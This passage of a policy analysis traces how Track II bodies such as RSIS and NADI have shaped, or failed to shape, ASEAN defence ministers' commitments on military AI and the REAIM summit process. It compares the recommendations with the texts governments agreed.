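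The article's example of a maritime exercise is more specific than anything in the agreed recommendations. Participants would test AI that analyses ship movements and predicts intent, and would use sea drones to cover a wide area. Governments could then use the results to work out confidence-building measures, such as notifying one another before sending drones near a maritime border or agreeing on a minimum level of human oversight. Notification seems the easier of the two, because neighbours can often see whether a drone has arrived unannounced but can't see how closely a human is supervising it.

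### RSIS's proposals and the agreed texts

The table compares RSIS's recommendations in 2021 and at Pattaya with what the delegates agreed.

| Year | RSIS proposal | Agreed text | Result | Similar proposals from others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Defence establishments should support civilian agencies against cyber threats and disinformation | The same, almost word for word | Adopted | None |
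| 2021 | Governments should involve all their agencies, teach media literacy, check facts and deter hackers | Involve all agencies and work with the private sector | Diluted: the specific measures are gone | A Malaysian speaker wanted to include the private sector |
| 2021 | ACICE and the ACDN should coordinate better; the ADMM should promote confidence-building measures for cyberspace | Use both bodies for cooperation on emerging technologies | Diluted: no confidence-building measures | Malaysia, on the ACDN |
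| 2021 | Defence establishments should help develop voluntary norms and international law for cyberspace | NADI may study ethical, policy and legal questions with other institutes | Mostly absent | Laos, on cooperation between institutes |
| 2025 | Existing ADMM bodies should monitor AI risks and share their reports with ministries | Add AI security to the work of existing bodies | Diluted: no sharing of reports | Malaysia and the Philippines |
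| 2025 | Defence representatives should discuss AI risks and responsible use with the civilian AI group | Encourage exchanges with the group, to advance AI against non-traditional threats | Adopted, with a different purpose | None at Pattaya |
| 2025 | Armed forces should explore non-combat AI in the Experts' Working Groups, and learn from exercises | Promote AI in the groups' projects, defence industry, education and confidence-building | Adopted, but without the limit to non-combat uses | Indonesia and Thailand |
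| 2025 | Defence representatives should discuss specific cyber threats with the CERT | Encourage exchanges with the CERT | Diluted: no specific threats | None at Pattaya |

The closest match is from 2021, when Tan's line about supporting civilian agencies appeared almost word for word in the agreed text. At Pattaya, the best evidence is a recommendation for "cross-pillar exchanges" with both the civilian AI group and the CERT, since no speaker there except Faizal had mentioned either body. But Faizal wanted the exchanges with the AI group to deal with risks and responsible use, whereas the main aim in the agreed text was to advance AI technology, with ministers remaining "mindful of risks".

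Even a close match doesn't prove that RSIS wrote the sentence, since another delegate may have raised the same point or the person drafting the report may already have had it in mind. Some of the ideas were also older than Muhammad Faizal's talk. In 2021 a Philippine general had suggested that the defence ministers coordinate with ASEAN's economic side, and in 2024 Vu Trong Quynh wanted them to work more closely with the digital ministers. The recommendation about AI in the Experts' Working Groups partly repeated the defence ministers' own idea, which they had encouraged in the joint statement that Faizal quotes.

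The most far-reaching recommendations agreed at Pattaya came from other countries. The delegates said that the ADMM "should develop" both the Code of Responsible Military AI and the Defence AI Code of Practice, almost the same titles that the Indonesian and Bruneian speakers had used. They did not merge the two codes or explain how they would differ, which suggests that they were collecting proposals more than negotiating a single text. They also dropped Alamsyah's demand that a code be binding. From Alamsyah's list they took a long-term roadmap for AI in defence and a centre for sharing intelligence on AI threats, although they said only that the ministers "could look into" the centre. The proposal for a permanent working group again failed to win agreement.

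RSIS's short online account of the meeting, *NADI Meeting on "Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence"*, is milder still, saying the delegates recommended that the ministers "consider developing" a code. It also omits the exchanges with the AI group and the CERT, the part of the agreed text closest to what RSIS's own researcher had proposed.

RSIS may have kept its proposals small because small ones are easier for every member to accept. They also suited Singapore, which hosts ACICE and would gain if it had more to do. But Indonesian and Philippine speakers also recommended using ACICE, so the idea was hardly Singapore's alone.

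### Meetings after Pattaya

The next meeting, in Brunei from 10 to 13 November 2025, was on "The Evolving Character of Warfare", a subject that could easily include AI. The Pattaya delegates planned an annual meeting in Manila in April 2026, a meeting in Thailand that June or July, and one in Vietnam that October or November. They had not yet chosen topics for the last two. No chairman's report from any of these meetings has been found, so it is unclear whether the delegates returned to the codes or what RSIS said about them.

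NADI's reports were still reaching officials in 2026. The heads of delegation at an online ADSOM meeting that year heard about NADI's work, according to *Sr. Lt. Gen. Nguyen Truong Thang attends ADSOM* in People's Army Newspaper.

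## Has this work affected what governments do about military AI?

ASEAN's defence ministers have issued one statement on military AI, in February 2025. NADI had recommended guidelines on the subject five months earlier, and the statement names bodies that RSIS's speaker had wanted to use, but there is no public evidence that NADI or the speaker influenced it. RSIS's most direct link to official talks is through the REAIM summits. In 2024, RSIS helped Singapore's defence ministry run a regional meeting to prepare for one of them.

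### What the defence ministers agreed

The ministers adopted the statement at a retreat in Penang, Malaysia, on 26 February 2025. The text that ASEAN (2025) published ends with four commitments:

1. Ministers will promote the responsible use of AI in defence, on the principle that accountability "can never be transferred to machines".
2. They will cooperate to narrow the gap between ASEAN's stronger and weaker armed forces, for example through training, joint research and transfers of technology.
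3. They will build shared knowledge of AI, including through the ASEAN Cyber Defence Network (ACDN), the ADMM's cybersecurity centre in Singapore (ACICE) and the Experts' Working Group on cyber security.
4. They will encourage all the Experts' Working Groups to include AI in their work "where appropriate".

None of these commitments comes with a deadline, a budget or a duty to report. The statement doesn't define AI or mention autonomous weapons, so the same commitments cover both engine maintenance and targeting. Its strongest language on weapons is in the preamble, where ministers recognise the need for safeguards, including "human judgement and control over the use of force", a phrase the four commitments don't repeat.

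The statement still has some value. Ten governments acknowledged that AI could lead to an arms race, miscalculation and overdependence, and could lower the threshold for conflict. They also noted that their own armed forces were already adopting AI. The first commitment would make it awkward for a government to blame the software if one of its systems hit the wrong target.

### What has followed

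At their next full meeting, in Kuala Lumpur on 31 October 2025, the ministers welcomed the AI statement, which they had already adopted in February, as the joint declaration published by ASEAN (2025) shows. The Star's *ADMM adopts Asean observer team, disaster protocol and AI defence statement* (2025) nevertheless quoted Malaysia's defence minister, Khaled Nordin, as announcing that the meetings would adopt it. The declaration says the statement promotes cooperation to "enhance collective defence capabilities in AI" but doesn't mention the statement's language on accountability.

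In a second text that day, on its long-term plans, ASEAN (2025) promised to use technology but did not name AI. The next day, the United States, China and the other partners joined ASEAN in adopting the ADMM-Plus (2025) joint statement, which did not name AI either.

NADI's meeting in Pattaya that August had asked for a good deal more:

| What NADI's delegates recommended | What ministers are known to have done |
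|---|---|
| Two codes on military AI | Adopted neither |
| A long-term roadmap for AI in defence | Adopted a roadmap for the ACDN, but none for AI |
| Looking into a centre for sharing intelligence on AI threats | Announced no such centre |
| Adding AI security to the work of the ACDN | Adopted guidelines for the ACDN, which the declaration describes without mentioning AI |

The lack of action in October 2025 proves little, because the Pattaya meeting had ended only two months earlier and officials have to review a proposal before ministers see it. ASEAN's January 2026 list of the ADMM's initiatives included the ACDN and ACICE but no body for AI.

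The following year offered a better chance. The Philippines, which was to chair the ministers' meetings, named AI as one of its key areas, according to The Star's *Philippines aims to push for practical defence cooperation for Asean members* (2025). On 28 October 2026 the ministers met in Cebu and adopted two documents, one for the ADMM's twentieth anniversary and one for the fiftieth of the Treaty of Amity and Cooperation. *Gibo pushes rules-based defense cooperation at ADMM-Plus* (Angeles, 2026) describes both as reaffirming shared principles and regional cooperation, and doesn't mention AI. A short news report could easily leave out a paragraph on AI, but it would probably have mentioned a new code.

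The next day, the Philippine defence secretary, Gilberto Teodoro, set out three priorities for the ADMM-Plus: international law, building on existing cooperation, and food and energy security. AI was not among them either. China sent only its defence attaché in Manila, the lowest-ranking representative it had ever sent, so the meeting was a poor place to discuss military AI with Beijing.

Work on protecting undersea infrastructure moved faster. Singapore and Thailand submitted a discussion paper on it to the same retreat where ministers adopted the AI statement, according to *Singapore Affirms Commitment to Regional Cooperation* (2025), from Singapore's defence ministry (MINDEF). By October Brunei had joined them as a sponsor, and the ministers adopted a concept paper with guiding principles, as MINDEF's *ASEAN Defence Ministers Reaffirm Commitment to Regional Peace* (2025) reports. NADI's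 delegates had discussed monitoring such infrastructure that spring but did not recommend it. They did recommend codes for AI, but no government is known to have sponsored one. This suggests that government sponsorship matters more to a proposal's progress than NADI's support.

### Did NADI or RSIS influence the statement?

The Pattaya meeting can't have influenced the joint statement, because it took place six months later. The chairman's report in RSIS's archive cites the statement, so Track II was following the ministers on that occasion.

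NADI's meetings in 2021 and 2024 could have had some influence, though the ministers' statement is much less detailed than the guidelines delegates asked for in 2024.

The best evidence that RSIS had an influence is the third commitment, which names the ACDN, ACICE and the working group on cyber security. At the September 2024 meeting, Muhammad Faizal had proposed using all three for work on AI. But an official who had never heard of NADI would probably have picked them too, since the ACDN and ACICE are the only two initiatives that ASEAN lists under cyber security. Faizal also proposed that defence ministers talk more with their counterparts in charge of digital policy. That is not among the commitments, although the ministers did welcome ASEAN's civilian guide to AI and its civilian working group in the preamble.

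They cited the United Nations' Pact for the Future and General Assembly Resolution 79/239, which is about military AI, but did not mention NADI there. The Kuala Lumpur declaration did note the "positive outcomes" of NADI's annual meeting and its role in making recommendations, but it didn't say which recommendations had been useful or mention the Pattaya meeting.

The UN resolution suggests another source for the statement, the REAIM summits. The Netherlands and South Korea, which started the summits, led the resolution and put key ideas from them into it, according to Manoj Harjani, who coordinates RSIS's Military Transformations Programme (*The REAIM “Blueprint for Action” Needs Skin in the Game*, 2025). Those ideas may have reached ASEAN's ministers through the UN, even though their statement doesn't mention the summits. A month before the retreat, only three ASEAN members (Singapore,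 Brunei and the Philippines) had endorsed the latest REAIM document, so the other seven may have found a UN resolution easier to cite.

An official could still have taken an idea home from a NADI meeting and put it in a draft without saying where it came from. But there is no way to confirm this from the published texts, and everything in them can be explained without NADI.

### The REAIM consultations in Singapore

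The REAIM summits began in The Hague in February 2023. The Netherlands and South Korea wanted governments to discuss military AI as a whole, because talks under an existing weapons convention covered only lethal autonomous weapons. Before the second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, the organisers held regional meetings, the first of them in Singapore on 26 and 27 February 2024.

Singapore's defence ministry hosted the REAIM regional consultations workshop in partnership with the Dutch and South Korean governments. RSIS's Military Transformations Programme co-organised it with the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a Geneva-based conflict mediator. Defence and foreign-affairs officials from 15 countries, including Singapore, exchanged views and looked for areas where they might cooperate, according to RSIS's *REAIM Regional Consultations Workshop* (2024). Brigadier-General Frederick Choo,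 of the defence ministry, gave the keynote address and called for strong governance of AI between and within nations.

The Singapore meeting was not a Track II meeting, although two of its organisers were outside government. A ministry hosted it, the participants came from defence and foreign ministries, and the purpose was to prepare for a summit of governments. A NADI recommendation has to get through several layers of officials before it reaches a minister, whereas in Singapore RSIS was helping to run a meeting of the officials themselves.

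RSIS doesn't say in its account whether its researchers helped choose the topics or changed anyone's mind. Organisers can have a lot of influence through the agenda and the choice of speakers, but they can also simply run the event a ministry asked for. Singapore later co-hosted the Seoul summit with Kenya, the Netherlands, South Korea and Britain. Harjani thought the regional meetings mattered most for smaller and poorer countries, which got a chance to work out their own positions.

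### What RSIS researchers wanted from the summits

Each REAIM summit has produced a document that states can endorse but that does not bind them. Support for the third fell sharply:

| Summit | Document | States endorsing | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | Nearly 60 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | About 60 | Yes | No |
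| A Coruña, Spain, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 45 by July 2026 | No | No |

In a January 2025 paper on the Seoul document, Harjani liked that it covered human control over the use of nuclear weapons, legal reviews of military AI, and how armed forces manage their data. But the document gave no guidance on how to carry any of this out, and no country had committed resources to doing so.

Legal reviews of military AI are difficult. A treaty supplementing the Geneva Conventions requires states to check whether a new weapon would break international law, but few states have the expertise to do this, and the treaty doesn't specify how to do it. Lawyers can examine a missile as a distinct object, whereas AI may be spread across many systems with different uses. ASEAN's members also prefer not to interfere in one another's affairs, which would make it awkward for them to help with each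 other's reviews.

Harjani proposed that each of the five co-hosts lead a working group on one issue. States that had endorsed the document could also support the work by funding the Global Commission on REAIM, an expert body that the Netherlands had set up. Regional organisations could adapt the recommendations to local conditions, and countries might be more willing to fund a regional scheme than a global one in which they had less say. Harjani thought Singapore was well placed to lead this in Southeast Asia, first by persuading more of its neighbours to endorse the document.

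The third summit was due in the second half of 2025 but was held on 4 and 5 February 2026. Three weeks later, 40 of the 85 states that attended had endorsed its document, according to *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (Harjani and Liu, 2026). Harjani and Mei Ching Liu, who are colleagues at RSIS, thought the summits had lost momentum because of the delay, and also pointed to the United States' worsening relations with both China and Europe.

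They compared the document with the Global Commission's report of September 2025, which made five core recommendations. States accepted the two on ethical and legal principles and on human responsibility. They left out a binding agreement to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, which nuclear-armed states would not want. They also left out a permanent forum for dialogue and a network of experts, probably because both would need funding.

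Endorsements may be a weaker sign of states' willingness to accept limits on military AI than Harjani and Liu suggest. If the documents have little effect without money, as Harjani had argued a year earlier, then a government gives up very little by endorsing one. The drop in endorsements from about 60 to 40 might reflect the state of diplomacy in early 2026 as much as anyone's plans for AI. The loss of both the United States and China is more serious, because their rivalry is the one that most worries the region. RSIS's China Programme held a workshop on AI and China's security strategy two days before the paper came out, but nothing suggests that the workshop fed into official talks.

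Kenya announced in June 2026 that it would host the next summit, in Nairobi on 7 and 8 April 2027. In a paper for RSIS that July, Harjani argued that the summit should not aim mainly at another document, and suggested three alternatives:

- Working groups could write guidelines on specific issues.
- A permanent forum could bring in the private sector, which often has no seat in talks between governments.
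- The regional consultations could do more to train officials and build up expertise.

Harjani thought the summits could work alongside the UN by dealing with more technical questions, such as how to test military AI systems and how AI affects commanders' decisions. States had held three days of informal UN talks on military AI in Geneva that June without settling on specific areas of agreement.

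The case for practical work is strong, but Harjani's own example shows how easily such work can stop. The idea of working groups came from a separate American declaration on military AI. The states that had endorsed it met in November 2024 and formed three groups, on assurance, accountability and oversight. A new administration took office in Washington two months later, and the work stopped. Working groups under REAIM would need sponsors whose support lasts longer, but the states at A Coruña had just declined to support new permanent bodies.

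There is little evidence so far that organisers have followed RSIS's advice. They held regional consultations again in 2025, after Harjani suggested making them permanent, but they might well have repeated a successful format anyway. The Nairobi summit will be a better test, although others also proposed most of these ideas.

### Does closeness to government help or hurt?

Scholars have argued for decades over whether Track II institutes are too close to governments. The Filipino political scientist Herman Kraft named the problem in *The Autonomy Dilemma of Track Two Diplomacy in Southeast Asia* (2000). Institutes need good relations with officials to be heard, but those relations make it harder to criticise official policy.

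People who run Track II dialogues tend to reply that access to governments is what makes the dialogues useful, and RSIS's own case for NADI rests on that access. In their view, an institute that governments trust can do things that a more detached one can't. The 2024 consultations are a fair example, because a ministry would be unlikely to ask a hostile critic to help organise a meeting for officials from 15 countries.

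In *When Does Track Two Matter?* (2010), the New Zealand scholar David Capie examined why some unofficial ideas catch on and others don't, and argued that circumstances matter as well as the people promoting the ideas. CSCAP's 2014 memorandum on undersea cables fits this argument well, since it drew little interest until sabotage had made the subject urgent. AI may be similar, because ASEAN's ministers acted on it when the UN and the REAIM summits were already discussing it.

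Kraft's worry applies to RSIS, given who funds it and who sits on its board, but its researchers do publish criticism. Harjani criticised the Seoul document four months after Singapore co-hosted the summit that produced it, in a paper that carried the usual notice that its views were the author's own.

But Singapore could easily accept this criticism, because Harjani wanted governments to do more of what Singapore already supported, with Singapore in the lead. None of the three papers on REAIM examines how Singapore's own armed forces use AI, which would be a harder test of independence. The preference for practical work among willing states is also close to the government's. At a Shangri-La Dialogue, Singapore's defence minister, Chan Chun Sing, called for "coalitions of the able and willing" to build trust in areas such as AI, according to The Straits Times' *Chan Chun Sing calls for more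 partnerships with like-minded countries*. RSIS may have influenced the ministry, the ministry may have influenced RSIS, or both may have reached the same view after watching large meetings achieve little.

RSIS's influence may soon be even harder to separate from that of Singapore's defence ministry. Singapore took over the chair of the ADMM on 29 October 2026 and will chair ASEAN in 2027, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore takes over ASEAN defence meetings chairmanship from the Philippines* (2026). NADI's host is meant to come from the country that chairs the ADMM, so RSIS should host NADI's annual meeting in 2027. The Experts' Working Groups also start a new cycle that year, under a protocol that Brunei and Singapore sponsored to help decide which groups get priority. Supporters of a working group on AI, which NADI's delegates have repeatedly left out of their recommendations, could then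 try again. If Singapore's ministry took up the idea, outsiders would have trouble telling whether RSIS had persuaded it.
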